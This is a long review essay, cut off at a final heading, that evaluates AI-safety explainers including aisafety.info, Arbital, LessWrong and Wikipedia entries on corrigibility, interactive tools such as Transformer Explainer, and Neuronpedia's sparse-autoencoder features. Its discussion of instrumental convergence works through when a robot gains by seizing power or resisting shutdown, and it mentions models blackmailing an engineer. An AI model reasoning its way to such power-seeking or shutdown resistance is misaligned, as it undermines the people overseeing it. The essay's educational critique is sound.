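According to its scope statement, the site exists to inform people about extinction risk from AI, "rather than to advocate for any particular policy to address it". Longterm Wiki's *AISafety.info* preserves the home page as it stood on 20 March 2026. The page opens with the claims "Smarter-than-human AI may come soon" and "It could lead to human extinction." Readers can follow four links for more arguments, including "AI can win a conflict against us" and "Experts are highly concerned".

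This is technically consistent with the scope statement, since the home page recommends no policy. But the editors do use the page to argue for a conclusion about the risk, so it isn't the neutral survey a reader might expect from the word "inform". They were more candid in AISafety.info's *Intro to AI safety*, where they promised to "explain and build a case for" existential risk.

The site's long essay, *A case for AI safety*, fits less well with another promise in the scope statement, to represent all the major positions where safety researchers disagree. It names eight prominent people who are worried, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, but no doubters. One sentence acknowledges that doubters exist, and another lists two of their views, that human-level AI is decades away and that people can control it like any other technology. The essay doesn't explain why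 anyone holds either view. It is also inconsistent about how much experts agree. Its summary says they disagree about whether people will lose control of AI, but a later passage refers to a "growing consensus among experts".

The essay is more careful about policy. It reports that a growing group of people see slowing or stopping AI development as a necessary first step, and adds that nobody can currently enforce a pause. It doesn't endorse the idea, but it expresses hope that readers will "demand better safeguards".

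Sceptical readers can find objections elsewhere on the site. *aisafety.info, the Table of Content*, an index made by an outside admirer, has sections headed "Not convinced?" and "Why not just?", with questions such as whether a superintelligence would be wise. AISafety.info's *What are some other introductions to AI safety?* links to a list of arguments that AI safety might matter less than the site's editors think. But someone who reads only the essay won't see any of this, and most of the objections in the index appear as questions for the site's writers to answer rather than as positions that informed people defend.

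### Checking two answers

The answer on instrumental convergence explains the basic idea well. It distinguishes a terminal goal, which someone values for its own sake, from an instrumental goal, which is a means to something else. Its example is a person who gives money to the poor only to make people better off, and who would stop on learning that the donations did no good. The answer also credits the argument to the right people, and the missing date does little harm because the argument is old.

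Near the end, the editors claim that the reasoning applies even to goals that sound limited, because more resources and power always raise the chance of success. This ignores the downsides of acquiring them. Suppose a robot already has a 99.9% chance of fetching one cup of coffee. Seizing power could add at most 0.1 percentage points. If the attempt carries even a 1% chance that alarmed people will switch the robot off first, the robot does better to just fetch the coffee. The claim is more plausible for a machine too powerful for anyone to stop, but the editors don't state that condition.

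The same gap weakens their conclusion that a goal-directed AI would by default want to take control of the world. They also don't mention any disagreement, including the challenge to goal preservation in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*. Adding a sentence to say that philosophers dispute parts of the argument would fix this.

AISafety.info's *AI is advancing fast* is about current systems and has become outdated much faster. The version the team posted on LessWrong uses figures from April 2025 and GPT-4o as its example of a capable model. The editors date several of their claims, and joke that they "haven't checked in the past hour" whether models have improved on a hard test called Humanity's Last Exam. They direct readers to the site for the latest version.

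The page is meant to show how fast AI is moving, but one of its figures is now badly out of date and understates the pace. The editors report that the time horizon of AI systems doubles every seven months, or grows about 3.3-fold a year. *METR Time Horizons* puts the later rate at one doubling every 3.5 months, or about tenfold a year, and METR's estimate in November 2026 was 3.6 months. The page also doesn't explain that the time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time.

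The page's figures for the growth of computing power have also been inconsistent from the start. According to the page, spending on the largest training runs grows 2.6-fold a year, and the computing power that each dollar buys grows 1.35-fold. Together, these rates give growth of about 3.5-fold a year, or roughly 43 million-fold between 2010 and 2024. Yet the editors write that computing power grew by "billions of times". They cite a study that reports growth of four to five times a year, which could produce an increase of that size. The rates may cover different periods, but a reader who checks the calculation will find only that the figures don't match.

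The editors handle disagreement better here than in the answer on instrumental convergence. They specify that the time horizon concerns coding tasks, which matters because *METR Time Horizons* points out that AI companies focus disproportionately on coding. They end by asking whether the trends will continue to human level, but they could have given one reason why some experts doubt that they will.

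### Early complaints and the redesign

Readers' main complaints at the soft launch were that the introduction left too much undefined, including what AI systems had become "capable" of, and that the site was hard to navigate. One commenter in *Stampy's AI Safety Info soft launch* complained that closing a question did not close the questions that had opened beneath it, so the page became more cluttered with every click. Readers also could not tell which question had led to which. Another reader wanted the page to scroll to an answer after a click. The team agreed that the navigation was confusing and said it already planned to change it.

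AISafety.info's new introduction deals with the first complaint fairly well. The older version was general, telling newcomers that many researchers regard alignment as "unsolved and difficult" and sending them to a set of links. The newer one has a page for each step of the argument. The page *AI is advancing fast* answers the question "Capable of what?" by listing things that AI systems can do, such as driving cars and predicting protein structures.

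The home page is simpler too. By March 2026 it had a short list of arguments, a box for asking Stampy a question and four advanced sections on topics such as alignment research and AI governance. This gives a beginner an obvious place to start. The site also hosts a copy of the outsider's index, which people who already know the field may prefer. The index's maker thought the site's original interface suited only beginners.

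### Visitors, money and staff

In a 2023 comment on AISafety.info's funding application, a team member reported that the site had 15,000 unique visitors in the previous 30 days. This was before the soft launch, and the team member warned that the figure was not very informative about the longer term. It is also too old to indicate how many people use the site now, and it doesn't measure how many visitors read an answer to the end.

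The application listed about $46,000 from a funder abbreviated as SHfHS and $54,000 from the Long-Term Future Fund, both for fellowships. Lightspeed Grants had offered $75,000 for a further fellowship. The first two amounts come to about $360 for each of the 280 live answers, but the actual cost per answer is hard to work out because the fellows also worked on unpublished drafts and volunteers wrote without pay.

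At that time, five to ten fellows worked remotely under Steven Kaas, and several programmers volunteered. Robert Miles was to oversee quality, and Chris Canal was to lead the developers. The team hoped to hire a chief executive if it could raise enough money.

The project's later appeal, *Keep Stampy Alive*, sought money to keep it running. By May 2026 the appeal had raised $395 of its $40,000 goal, enough to fund a skeleton crew for about two days. The full amount would have covered three or four months of the team's usual spending. The project's donation page, *Stampy's AI Safety Info*, lists the charity Ashgro as its host.

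In the appeal, Stampy's AI Safety Info promised to finish a chatbot "that MIRI is happy with". MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is where Yudkowsky and Soares work, and it campaigns for an international halt to the development of superhuman AI. Its staff know the arguments well and could catch many technical mistakes. But a chatbot that has to satisfy MIRI may be less reliable on positions that MIRI rejects, so it would help if the team also sought a sceptic's approval.

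### Whether people still need the site

In 2023, Stampy's main advantage was that it could search recent documents and link to them, which many chatbots could not do. That advantage has mostly gone. In *AI is advancing fast*, the site's editors credited GPT-4o with searching the web, giving sensible advice and tutoring competently. The 2024 recordings show that Stampy ran on Anthropic's Claude, which anyone could use directly. The team wrote in its appeal that more money would let it make the chatbot "actually useful" for helping people reason well.

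Stampy draws on a smaller and more carefully chosen set of documents than a general chatbot does. This may keep out some nonsense, but it also keeps out many critics. There seems to be no published comparison of the two. Someone could easily run one by putting the same 50 questions to both, hiding which system wrote each answer, and having a safety researcher and an informed sceptic mark the answers for accuracy and fairness.

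There is a stronger case for keeping the written answers than for keeping the chatbot. Everyone who opens an aisafety.info page sees the same text, so a teacher can assign it, a critic can quote it, and an editor can correct a mistake for every later reader. A general chatbot may give two people different answers to the same question, and neither can be sure what the other saw. The site's list of questions also helps people who don't yet know what to ask.

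The answers may reach people who never visit the site. Contributors release their work under a permissive licence, and the team publishes its dataset, so companies can easily use the answers to train general chatbots. Those chatbots could then repeat any mistakes on the site to readers who can't edit the answers.

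## Concept wikis from Arbital to LessWrong

An aisafety.info answer is the same for every reader, whether or not they have the background to follow it. Arbital, a wiki that grew out of an idea by Eliezer Yudkowsky, was an attempt to match explanations to readers. Its makers hoped it would become the successor to Wikipedia, according to *Arbital has been imported to LessWrong* (2025). People used it mostly to write about alignment and mathematics.

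### Pages that declare their prerequisites

Arbital's writers could record what a page required and what it taught, whereas a link on most wikis shows only that two pages are related. In Arbital's example, a page on multiplication requires addition. The software marked each prerequisite as "not known", "known" or "wanted" for each reader.

When a reader asked to learn a concept, Arbital's software worked backwards from it, using a procedure that Arbital published for its writers. It took the requested concepts, removed those the reader already knew and found a page to teach each of the rest. It repeated this for the prerequisites of those pages until none were missing, then ordered the pages so that each prerequisite came before the pages that needed it.

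Designers of online textbooks had tried this before. InterBook, for example, put a red dot beside links that a reader wasn't ready for, and had a button that listed the pages to read first. On Arbital, several people could write pages on the same concept, so the software also had to choose between them. Other things being equal, it chose the page with fewer prerequisites. This kept reading lists short, but it also favoured pages whose writers had forgotten to list a prerequisite.

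The weakest part of Arbital was its record of what each reader knew. As Arbital explained to its users, it counted a prerequisite as learned once they had gone through a page that taught it. The experiments on explainer videos suggest that this greatly overestimates what readers learn.

### A path through Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule is the law of probability for working out how much new evidence should change one's mind. Arbital's *Bayes' rule* guide began with a question about what readers wanted and gave them 1, 3, 8 or 12 pages depending on the answer.

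Only two yes-or-no settings determined which of the four lists a reader got, whether they wanted the rule's different mathematical forms and whether they wanted its wider implications. A reader who wanted neither got three pages. A reader who wanted only the implications got five more, including one on why extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, and a reader who wanted both got another four on other forms of the equation. A reader who wanted only the mathematical forms was assumed to be good at algebra and in a hurry, and got a single page.

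The third page on the longer lists is by Yudkowsky (2016), in *Introduction to Bayes' rule*. Suppose 20% of patients have a disease, so the odds of being sick are 1 to 4. A test comes back positive for 90% of sick patients and 30% of healthy ones, so a positive result is three times as likely if the patient is sick. Bayes' rule multiplies the two:

prior odds × relative likelihoods = posterior odds

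(1 : 4) × (3 : 1) = (3 : 4)

Among people who test positive, there are three sick patients for every four healthy ones, so the chance of being sick is 3/7, or about 43%. Counting people gives the same answer. Out of 100 patients, 18 of the 20 sick ones and 24 of the 80 healthy ones test positive, so 18 of the 42 who test positive are sick.

The text of the page changed with the reader's path. At one point, readers whose path included a later page on the logarithmic form saw "More on this later", while everyone else saw a link to a page on the strength of evidence. Such text is easy to break, and one reader who proposed an edit found that the underlying code had started to appear on the page.

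Writers who declared prerequisites could still miss some. A commenter named Dewi Morgan complained that a page about odds never explained what odds were or how they differed from probabilities. Another reader said one or two worked examples were not enough and wanted about ten practice problems. Practice problems would also have given the software a better way to measure what readers knew.

All this took a lot of writing. Arbital's advice to writers describes how Yudkowsky planned the Bayes pages for readers with several levels of mathematical knowledge, and often wrote the basic pages first to keep track of what he had already explained. A small team could do this for one important theorem, but an encyclopedia needed many more writers willing to do the same.

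### Why Arbital failed to grow

In *What's up with Arbital?* (2017), Arbital's founder wrote that the team had looked for people to explain mathematics but could not find enough who would spend the time. Answering a question on a forum brings credit immediately, while an explanation takes much longer to write and brings little.

The team then turned to hosting debates. In December 2016, *Arbital as single conversational locus* (alexei and Eric B, 2016) offered the site as a new home for discussions that had scattered as LessWrong declined. People told the founder they would love a platform for debates, but they imagined "someone else writing all the content". The team also disagreed about its approach, moved too slowly and never decided what users should do once they arrived. By 2017 the founder was planning a blogging platform instead.

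Commenters offered another explanation, that Arbital had kept people out. Some thought it was still invite-only, and one had tried unsuccessfully to create an account. By default, users could only propose comments, which needed approval. The founder replied that sign-ups now worked and that the team had invited many people, but conceded that they had worried about trolls too early and had probably missed a chance to open up.

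Both explanations are plausible. Aisafety.info invited anyone to edit and paid some of its writers, yet it has only a few hundred answers, which supports the founder's view that writers are scarce. But the founder overstated the problem by comparing people's unwillingness to write to gravity, since unpaid volunteers wrote Wikipedia. Arbital never fully opened to the public, so nobody knows how many writers it could have attracted.

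### The move to LessWrong

By 2025, Arbital's pages loaded slowly or not at all, and nobody could register or log in, though its founder had thought it "pretty certain" in 2017 that the platform would not go away. In February 2025, the LessWrong team worked with MIRI to move Arbital's public pages to LessWrong, including about 250,000 words by Yudkowsky.

LessWrong preserved Arbital's pages better than the system that connected them. It imported the paths and prerequisites in a limited, read-only form, so writers can't add them to new pages. Arbital's alternative versions of a page became tabs, which LessWrong still calls lenses. Someone who dislikes a page can write a new tab instead of rewriting the existing one and getting into a dispute with its author. The tabs that readers like most appear first.

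LessWrong's team also compiled a fixed reading list, *Eliezer's Lost Alignment Articles* (2025), with 38 entries. The team picked the pages it found most engaging and valuable, and paid test readers to review its choices. It ordered the list so that people who start at the top won't miss any major prerequisites. Arbital's software was supposed to arrange such a sequence for each reader individually. A beginner may well find the fixed list easier to use, but someone who already knows half of it has to work out what to skip. Neither Yudkowsky nor MIRI endorsed the selection.

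Some of the vocabulary is dated. The list explains that "Context disaster", the title of its third entry, is what people now call misgeneralisation. A student who learned about goal misgeneralisation from a video would be unlikely to search for the older name.

### How the LessWrong wiki works

Most of LessWrong's wiki articles are also tags, the labels that users attach to forum posts. Clicking a tag opens an explanation of the concept with a list of posts about it underneath, sorted by users' votes on how relevant each post is. The Effective Altruism Forum copied this arrangement, which EA Wiki's *Effective Altruism Wiki FAQ* calls "a clever innovation". An article can then be useful even when its explanation lacks detail, because the reader can go straight to the posts.

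Any user can create a tag or edit its article, and the LessWrong team reviews new tags and settles disputes. The team set a higher standard for changes to the best Arbital pages, especially those written in one author's voice. A sceptic who wants to challenge one of Yudkowsky's arguments would therefore usually have to write a separate tab and depend on LessWrong's readers liking it.

Moderators can grade tags from Stub to Featured under *The LessWrong Tag Grading Scheme* (Ruby, 2021). A C-Class tag has an adequate description and five to ten decent posts. An A-Class tag needs a clear and enjoyable explanation, links to related concepts and nearly all the relevant posts, possibly with "a dash of humor". The criteria measure how well a tag helps someone explore a subject. They don't require anyone to check the facts, cite a source for each claim or represent critics, so a one-sided article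 could still get the top grade.

Readers can also "like" an article, which moves it up the site's list of concepts. Likes from users with a high reputation on the site count for more. Soon after the Arbital import, a commenter who seems to have been on the team wrote that much of the score came from two people who had gone through the list together, so the ranking at that point mainly reflected what those two found interesting.

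### Corrigibility on three wikis

A corrigible AI lets people correct it or shut it down. LessWrong's entry, *Corrigibility*, is the imported Arbital text with later edits, so the two wikis share a definition. Under that definition, a corrigible agent doesn't interfere with what people would intuitively see as attempts to correct it, even though it seems to have reasons to resist. An agent that actively helped, for instance by rebuilding its shutdown button after someone destroyed it, would meet a stronger standard. The entry leaves this standard out of the basic definition because people might not want an AI that tries to help them shut it down.

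Wikipedia's unpublished article *Draft:AI corrigibility* defines corrigibility as the degree to which a system "tolerates or assists" its operators' attempts to change it or shut it down. This is easier to read than Arbital's definition, and treating corrigibility as a matter of degree probably suits real systems better. But "tolerates or assists" merges the two standards that Arbital separated. A student who read only the draft might not see why a machine that helps people switch it off could be a problem.

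As Wikipedia expects, the draft cites a numbered reference for its account of why an AI might resist correction. Its section on risks and criticisms includes the objection that a corrigible AI with no values of its own would obey anyone who controlled it, including someone who wanted to do harm. Teachers should mention this objection because it is likely to be one of the first that students think of.

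The same worry came up in a public argument about Anthropic's Claude. Critics complained that AI safety researchers would call a model dangerous whether it resisted people who tried to turn it evil or gave in to them. In *Why Worry About Incorrigible Claude?*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander recalls replying to one such critic with a link to the 2015 wiki entry on corrigibility. The entry showed that people in the field had wanted AIs to accept correction for almost a decade, and had not made up the demand after the experiment. Alexander later called the reply "more of a point-winning exercise" than something that would convince anyone. The entry was good evidence of what people believed in 2015, but the critic needed a reason to agree with them.

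### A wiki that language models write

Arbital ran short of writers, but language models can now produce as many pages as anyone wants. They do most of the writing and updating for Longterm Wiki, a reference site on AI risk, which leaves the problem of checking what they write.

Longterm Wiki's software looks for news, scores each item for relevance and assigns some items to wiki pages. The site's *Auto-Update News* logs 200 items from nine runs, and the software assigned 40 of them to pages. The runs in the visible part of the log took place between 9 and 17 March 2026.

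Many of the items were not news. The software gave "Introducing OpenAI", the company's founding announcement from December 2015, a score of 95 in three separate runs but never assigned it to a page. A 2016 post about a paper on AI safety problems scored 95 twice, and the software assigned it to a page on 15 March but not on 17 March. Old sources can be useful in an encyclopedia, but software that treats them as news is a poor way to keep pages current.

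The choice of sources is also lopsided. Of the 50 items with the highest scores, 42 came from OpenAI's own blog. Longterm Wiki rates that blog as highly reliable, but gives only a medium rating to LessWrong and to its own searches for news about AI legislation. OpenAI's blog is reliable about what the company has announced, but much less so about how well its safety measures work.

Longterm Wiki also gives its pages quality scores, such as 65.0 for its page on long-horizon autonomous tasks. A reader can't tell from a single number whether a page contains errors or is merely incomplete. The site's data for its *Corrigibility* entry has an empty source list and no "canonical facts". The article itself may still cite sources, but this data can't be used to check it automatically.

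The claims in *Corrigibility Research*, Longterm Wiki's summary of work on the topic, hold up fairly well. It defines corrigibility as a disposition to cooperate with correction, which is closer to Arbital's stronger standard than to its basic one, though people in the field use both. It also states that nearly all agents have a reason to preserve their goals, which is the standard but disputed argument.

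Its claim that corrigibility remains an open problem, because none of the proposals it covers meets every requirement, needs updating. *Corrigibility Transformation*, a 2026 paper from the machine learning conference ICML, also states that earlier work had not specified goals that were both corrigible and competitive with the alternatives. It presents a way to make a corrigible version of almost any goal without reducing performance. Other researchers may find faults in the method, but a student who read only the summary, or only the LessWrong entry as it stood after a March 2025 edit, would not know that the method existed.

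## Interactive explainers of neural networks and alignment

Arbital's software adapted a page to suit its reader, whereas an explorable explanation lets readers change an input and see what follows. Victor (2011), in *Explorable Explanations*, used the example of a proposal to charge California's car owners $18 a year to pay for state parks. Readers could drag the $18 up or down, and the text would update to show the parks' new budget and whether the parks could stay open.

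Victor complained that most interactive widgets "dump the user in a sandbox" without explaining anything. An author still has to guide the reader and raise questions worth testing. In a 2024 postscript, Victor wrote that people now used the term "explorable explanation" for almost "any article with interactive pictures", though it originally meant a written argument that readers could rebut by changing its assumptions. The best-known interactive pages about AI are closer to the newer meaning, since they teach how a neural network works and don't make arguments about risk.

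### Training a network in the browser

TensorFlow Playground, which Google researchers released in 2016, trains a tiny neural network while the user watches. The network learns to predict whether a dot on a square is orange or blue from its position. At each step, the software compares the predictions with the true colours and adjusts the network's weights, the strengths of its connections, to reduce the error. As *Quantum Machine Learning Playground* (2025) explains, users choose the number of layers and neurons, and the picture of the network's predictions changes during training.

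Suppose the blue dots form a cluster with a ring of orange dots around it. If the user removes all the hidden layers, the ones between input and output, and gives the network only the two coordinates, it can only divide the square with a straight line, so it can't separate the colors however long it trains. With a hidden layer of four neurons, the boundary soon bends around the blue cluster, which shows the user in about a minute why networks need hidden layers.

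Google built the Playground into a machine learning course for its employees and later opened the course to the public, according to *GAN Lab* (2018). The survey *Visual Analytics in Deep Learning* (2018) called it a "go-to tool" for learning how networks behave. The evidence that people learn from it is weaker. The conclusion of *Direct-Manipulation Visualization of Deep Networks* (2017), by the Playground's makers, mentions positive comments and playful use, which suggest that people enjoyed the tool.

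### Following a sentence through a language model

*Transformer Explainer* (Cho, Kim and colleagues, 2024) does something similar for the transformer, the design behind most language models. The web page runs GPT-2, a small model that OpenAI released in 2019, in the user's browser. More than 490,000 people have used the page.

The user types some text and watches it pass through the model. GPT-2 first splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each one into a list of numbers. The lists pass through a series of blocks. In each block, a mechanism called attention lets every token draw information from the tokens before it, and a small network then processes each token. At the end, the model scores every token in its vocabulary on how well it would continue the text. Clicking on a component opens an animation of its calculations.

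The last step turns the scores into probabilities with a formula called softmax:

pᵢ = e^(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ/T)

Here zᵢ is the score of word i, pᵢ is its probability and T is the temperature, which the user sets with a slider. Suppose the text is "The librarian switched off the" and only three words are in the running:

| Next word | Score | Probability at T = 0.5 | Probability at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
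| light | 2 | 86.7% | 50.6% |
| machine | 1 | 11.7% | 30.7% |
| radio | 0 | 1.6% | 18.6% |

At a temperature of 0.5, dividing the scores by T gives 4, 2 and 0. Raising e to these powers gives about 54.6, 7.4 and 1, which add up to 63, so "light" has a probability of 54.6/63, or 86.7%. At a temperature of 2, the divided scores are 1, 0.5 and 0, and the same calculation gives "light" a probability of 50.6%. People often call temperature a creativity control. Raising it makes the model more likely to pick a word it scored lower, but doesn't change the scores themselves.

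### What people learned from it

Cho and colleagues tested Transformer Explainer on 90 people who were interested in generative AI but knew little about it. They randomly assigned each person to the tool, a blog post or a video series by the mathematics channel 3Blue1Brown, and cut the irrelevant parts of the post and videos. Participants had up to 45 minutes to study and then took a closed-book quiz of seven multiple-choice questions.

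The tool's users answered 73.3% of the questions correctly, significantly more than either of the other groups. Those who watched the videos rated their own understanding about as highly as the tool's users did, but scored about as low as the blog's readers. This looks like the illusion of understanding found in other experiments after explainer videos.

The researchers measured enjoyment separately. Participants found the tool more enjoyable and interesting than the blog or the videos, but its average rating for clarity was only 3.07 out of 5. In an earlier study, 74% of the 145 people who tried both the tool and a blog post preferred the tool. That study asked people only about their experience, so it isn't evidence of learning.

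Some people in the earlier study had not known "what to look at first", so the researchers added a 20-step guide. Participants in the later study rated the guide the tool's most useful feature, which supports Victor's point about sandboxes. Because users also had the guide, the quiz result can't show how much the sliders and animations helped. Cho and colleagues think interactivity mattered, partly because users did comparatively badly on the one topic without interactive elements of its own, but that question may have been harder.

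There are other reasons for caution. The researchers were testing their own tool, and in their main statistical comparisons they tested only for an advantage in its favour. They excluded 38 of the original 128 participants for reasons such as failing attention checks or spending too little time on the material, so the result applies to people who make an effort. The quiz came straight after the session and did not test the mathematics.

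Cho and colleagues built the temperature slider partly to correct the misconception that temperature controls creativity. Yet one participant liked using the settings to choose "how much creativity I want it to have", which suggests that people can still hold the misconception after using the tool.

### Why Distill stopped

Distill, a machine learning journal, tried to make interactive articles a normal way to publish research. Its first subjects included attention and a network that generates handwriting, according to Y Combinator's launch announcement, *Distill*. Readers could change a model and immediately see what happened. In a later article, Gabriel Goh used interactive diagrams to explain momentum, a method for speeding up training. In a little over a year, the journal had more than a million readers and its papers averaged 23 citations each, according to Distill (2018).

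Distill's editors had expected that a proper journal would earn authors academic credit and so encourage more of this work. When they announced a break in July 2021, they wrote that they no longer believed this (Distill, 2021). In their view, open-minded institutions valued good articles wherever they appeared, and conservative ones didn't change their minds. The main obstacle was that each article took enormous effort and required skill in both science and design. Arbital's founder had also found too few people willing to explain mathematics.

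Distill's editors were also exhausted. They were volunteers who spent more than 50 hours on some early submissions and coached authors whom they might later have to reject. Because some critics thought the journal existed to promote its editors, the editors held back articles of their own that they thought readers would value. The break was supposed to last a year, but Distill now describes it as indefinite.

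No single publication has taken over Distill's role. Authors can use its free template on their own websites, or submit to VISxAI, a workshop on visual explanations of AI. University teams have built tools for different kinds of models, such as Diffusion Explainer for image generators. Anthropic publishes interactive articles about how its models work internally, and their authors include Chris Olah, who helped write Distill's announcement. Cho and colleagues warn that these articles often require a deep background in machine learning.

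Publishing this way is faster, but authors lose the editors' coaching. They also lose a neutral place to publish, which Distill's editors thought was important for researchers from different institutions. For example, an article about Anthropic's model on Anthropic's own website has no outside editor.

### *AI Safety for Fleshy Humans*

Nicky Case, who made the online game *The Evolution of Trust*, wrote *AI Safety for Fleshy Humans* for people with no technical background. The introduction and first part, on the past, present and possible futures of AI, came out in May 2024. The second part, on the problems, came out in August 2024, and the third, on proposed solutions, in December 2025. Case made the series with Hack Club, a community of teenage programmers.

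The introduction breaks up its text with comics about a "Robot Catboy Maid" and has side topics that open inside the page when clicked. It relies on these and on flashcards much more than on simulations. Readers can choose how much to read, but they can't change an assumption and see a conclusion change, so it isn't an explorable explanation in Victor's sense.

The flashcards use spaced repetition, in which the gap between reviews grows each time the reader remembers a card. Case calculates that if the gap doubled each time, fifteen reviews would in theory be enough to remember a card for 90 years. Testing yourself is a good way to remember a fact, but Case tells readers to judge whether their own answers were "close enough", and people who have misunderstood an argument are badly placed to judge that. Someone can also memorize a definition of instrumental convergence from a card and still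 be unable to tell which library machine would resist being switched off.

Case organises the subject around a contrast between logic (step-by-step thinking) and intuition (all-at-once recognition). Case treats specification gaming and instrumental convergence as problems with logic. The problems with intuition include learning people's prejudices, failing in new situations and goal misgeneralisation. This contrast clearly introduces ideas that beginners often confuse. Case also covers bioterrorism, surveillance by tyrants and cybercrime, which gives readers a broader view of AI safety than aisafety.info does.

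Case is fairly open about disagreement, calling the introduction "slightly opinionated", naming Yann LeCun and the AI researcher Melanie Mitchell as prominent doubters, and telling readers that a list of worried experts can't settle the question. But the introduction doesn't give the doubters' reasons, and it mentions them in a list of "misconceptions about AI Safety", so readers may think their view is one of the misconceptions.

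A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *AI Safety for Fleshy Humans* objected to its claim that AI changed from logic to intuition in about 2000. The commenter would have chosen 2012, when a neural network won a major image recognition contest by a wide margin, and thought the examples looked cherry-picked, but acknowledged that Case calls this model of AI's history an oversimplification.

Case's claim that AI since 2000 has had "very poor logic", and that nobody knows how to combine logic with intuition, is the one that most needs checking. Case's evidence in 2024 was that image generators could not reliably draw four objects in the right arrangement. By December 2025 ChatGPT had done so on its first try, and Case added a dated correction in an expandable note. Readers who don't open the note see only the old claim with its 2024 date.

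Case's broader claim that models are very poor at logic is now out of date too. Models have completed long software tasks in METR's tests, and a model can't do a day's programming by recognition alone. Case's related safety concern holds up better. Models still aren't easy to check, because their written reasoning may not show what produced their behaviour.

### Small models, idle sliders and broken pages

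Interactive tools can mislead users about the scale of neural networks. A Playground network with two inputs, hidden layers of four and two neurons, and one output has 25 adjustable numbers, and the user can look at every neuron. The smallest version of GPT-2 has about 124 million adjustable numbers, roughly five million times as many. Someone who has used only the Playground might reasonably wonder why researchers don't just look inside a model to find out what its goals are.

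Transformer Explainer uses a real language model, GPT-2, but hides much of its size by showing one block and one attention head at a time. GPT-2 was also never trained to be an assistant, so the tool can show how a chatbot generates its next word, but not why one refuses a request or blackmails an engineer.

Users can also move a slider back and forth without learning much. A teacher could first ask whether any temperature would make "machine" more likely than "light" in the example above. Students who say yes will find that raising the temperature brings the two probabilities closer but never reverses their order. They then have a wrong prediction to explain, which they wouldn't have if they had only watched the bars move.

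Interactive pages also break more easily than text. Red Blob Games, a site of interactive tutorials, says it used Java applets and then Flash in the 2000s, neither of which runs in current browsers. Distill used standard web formats and had its articles copied to the Internet Archive, according to its *Information for Archivists & Librarians*. Another precaution is to make a static version. *Living Papers* describes a toolkit that produces an interactive page and an ordinary PDF from the same source, so the explanation can survive even if the controls stop working.

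### What a simulation can show about alignment

Goal misgeneralisation suits simulation. A page could let readers set how often the coin appears at the right-hand end of the training levels, train a small agent, then move the coin and see where the agent goes. For specification gaming, readers could write the cleaning robot's reward and see whether the robot still covers the lens.

An interactive tool could explain part of the argument about seizing power. The coffee-fetching robot was already almost certain to succeed, so it had little to gain from seizing power. Suppose instead that it has only a 50% chance of fetching the coffee, and that seizing power would guarantee success unless people stopped it first. The attempt is worthwhile whenever the chance of being stopped is below 50%. With a slider for each of these two chances, a reader could find the condition that aisafety.info's answer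 leaves out. But the reader couldn't learn from the sliders which settings describe a real AI system, or whether real systems choose actions by this kind of calculation.

The same problem affects any page that calculates the chance of catastrophe. Suppose the author divides the argument into five steps and asks readers how likely each step is if the earlier ones have happened. A reader who enters 80% for every step gets an overall chance of 33%, and one who enters 50% gets 3%. Such a page would help two people find the step they disagree about, which is close to what Victor wanted. But the author chose the steps, and readers can't use the sliders to add a path to disaster, or a way of preventing one, that the author didn't think of.

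Case's question of what humane values are is even less suited to simulation. A simulation could show what an AI would do if it gave future people half as much weight as people alive today, but readers would still have to decide whether half is right.

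## Neuronpedia and other tools for looking inside models

Neuronpedia is a free website where anyone can search and alter the internal activity of real language models. The raw activity is hard to read because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so Neuronpedia mostly shows features, which are patterns of activity that often match a single concept. Researchers extract features with a tool called a sparse autoencoder (SAE).

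### How a sparse autoencoder works

At each layer, GPT-2 Small represents a token as 768 numbers. In a Northeastern University teaching example, an SAE turns these into a list of 16,384 numbers, most of them zero. Each position in the longer list is a feature. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) states that typically less than 1% of the features are active at once. The method is based on the assumptions that a model stores more concepts than it has numbers by giving each concept its own direction, and that only a few matter at any moment.

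An SAE has an encoder, which finds the active features, and a decoder, which uses them to rebuild the original numbers. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, give the standard version:

encoder: z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

decoder: x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

loss: ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

Here x is the model's activity, z is the list of features and x̂ is the rebuilt activity. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts the weights W and the offsets b to minimise the average loss. The first part of the loss is the reconstruction error, and the second is the sum of the feature activations multiplied by λ, which sets how heavily the loss penalises them.

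Suppose the activity has only two numbers, (3, 4), and the SAE has three features with the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). Multiplying the activity by each direction gives 3, 4 and 5. If the encoder's offsets are −5, −5 and −0.1, the results are −2, −1 and 4.9, and ReLU turns them into 0, 0 and 4.9. The decoder, which has no offset in this example, multiplies 4.9 by (0.6, 0.8) and gets (2.94, 3.92), close to the original. The squared error is 0.01. If λ is 0.1, the penalty is 0.49 and the loss is 0.50. Using the first two features instead, at strengths 3 and 4, would rebuild the activity perfectly, but the penalty would bring the loss to 0.70, so training favours the single feature.

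The SAE learns its features without labelled concepts, so they have no names until someone works out what each one responds to.

### Reading a feature page

Each feature has its own page on Neuronpedia. *SAE Features*, the site's user guide, says the page "can seem a little overwhelming at first". The page lists the texts that activate the feature most strongly and the tokens whose scores the feature raises or lowers most when the model predicts the next token. The feature's label, at the top left, usually comes from a language model that has seen some of the same texts. Visitors can vote on the label, add their own or type in a sentence to see whether it activates the feature.

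A feature's label doesn't always match the tokens it promotes. On Neuronpedia, GPT-4o-mini labeled one feature "technical descriptions of user interfaces and their functionalities", but the tokens it promotes most are "typical", "example" and "sample", along with the Turkish word for "example". The feature is active on 0.041% of tokens, or about one in 2,400.

The text that activates a feature can also differ from the text it promotes. Another feature on Neuronpedia, labeled "documentation links and related topics", promotes "Introduction", "Concepts" and "Installation" but lowers the score of "documentation". Perhaps it is active where the word "documentation" has already appeared and a section heading comes next. A student could test that guess by typing in the start of a software manual.

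Steering means adding a feature's direction to the model's activity while it writes. In the example above, steering with the third feature at a strength of 10 would change (3, 4) to (9, 12). Neuronpedia's *Steering* explains how to do this with a slider, which also accepts negative strengths. The ordinary model and the steered one reply side by side to the same message. If turning up a feature labeled "cats" makes the model write much more about cats, the label probably describes something the feature does. Very strong steering can turn the reply into nonsense, so students should start low and raise the strength gradually.

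### Tracing an answer from Dallas to Austin

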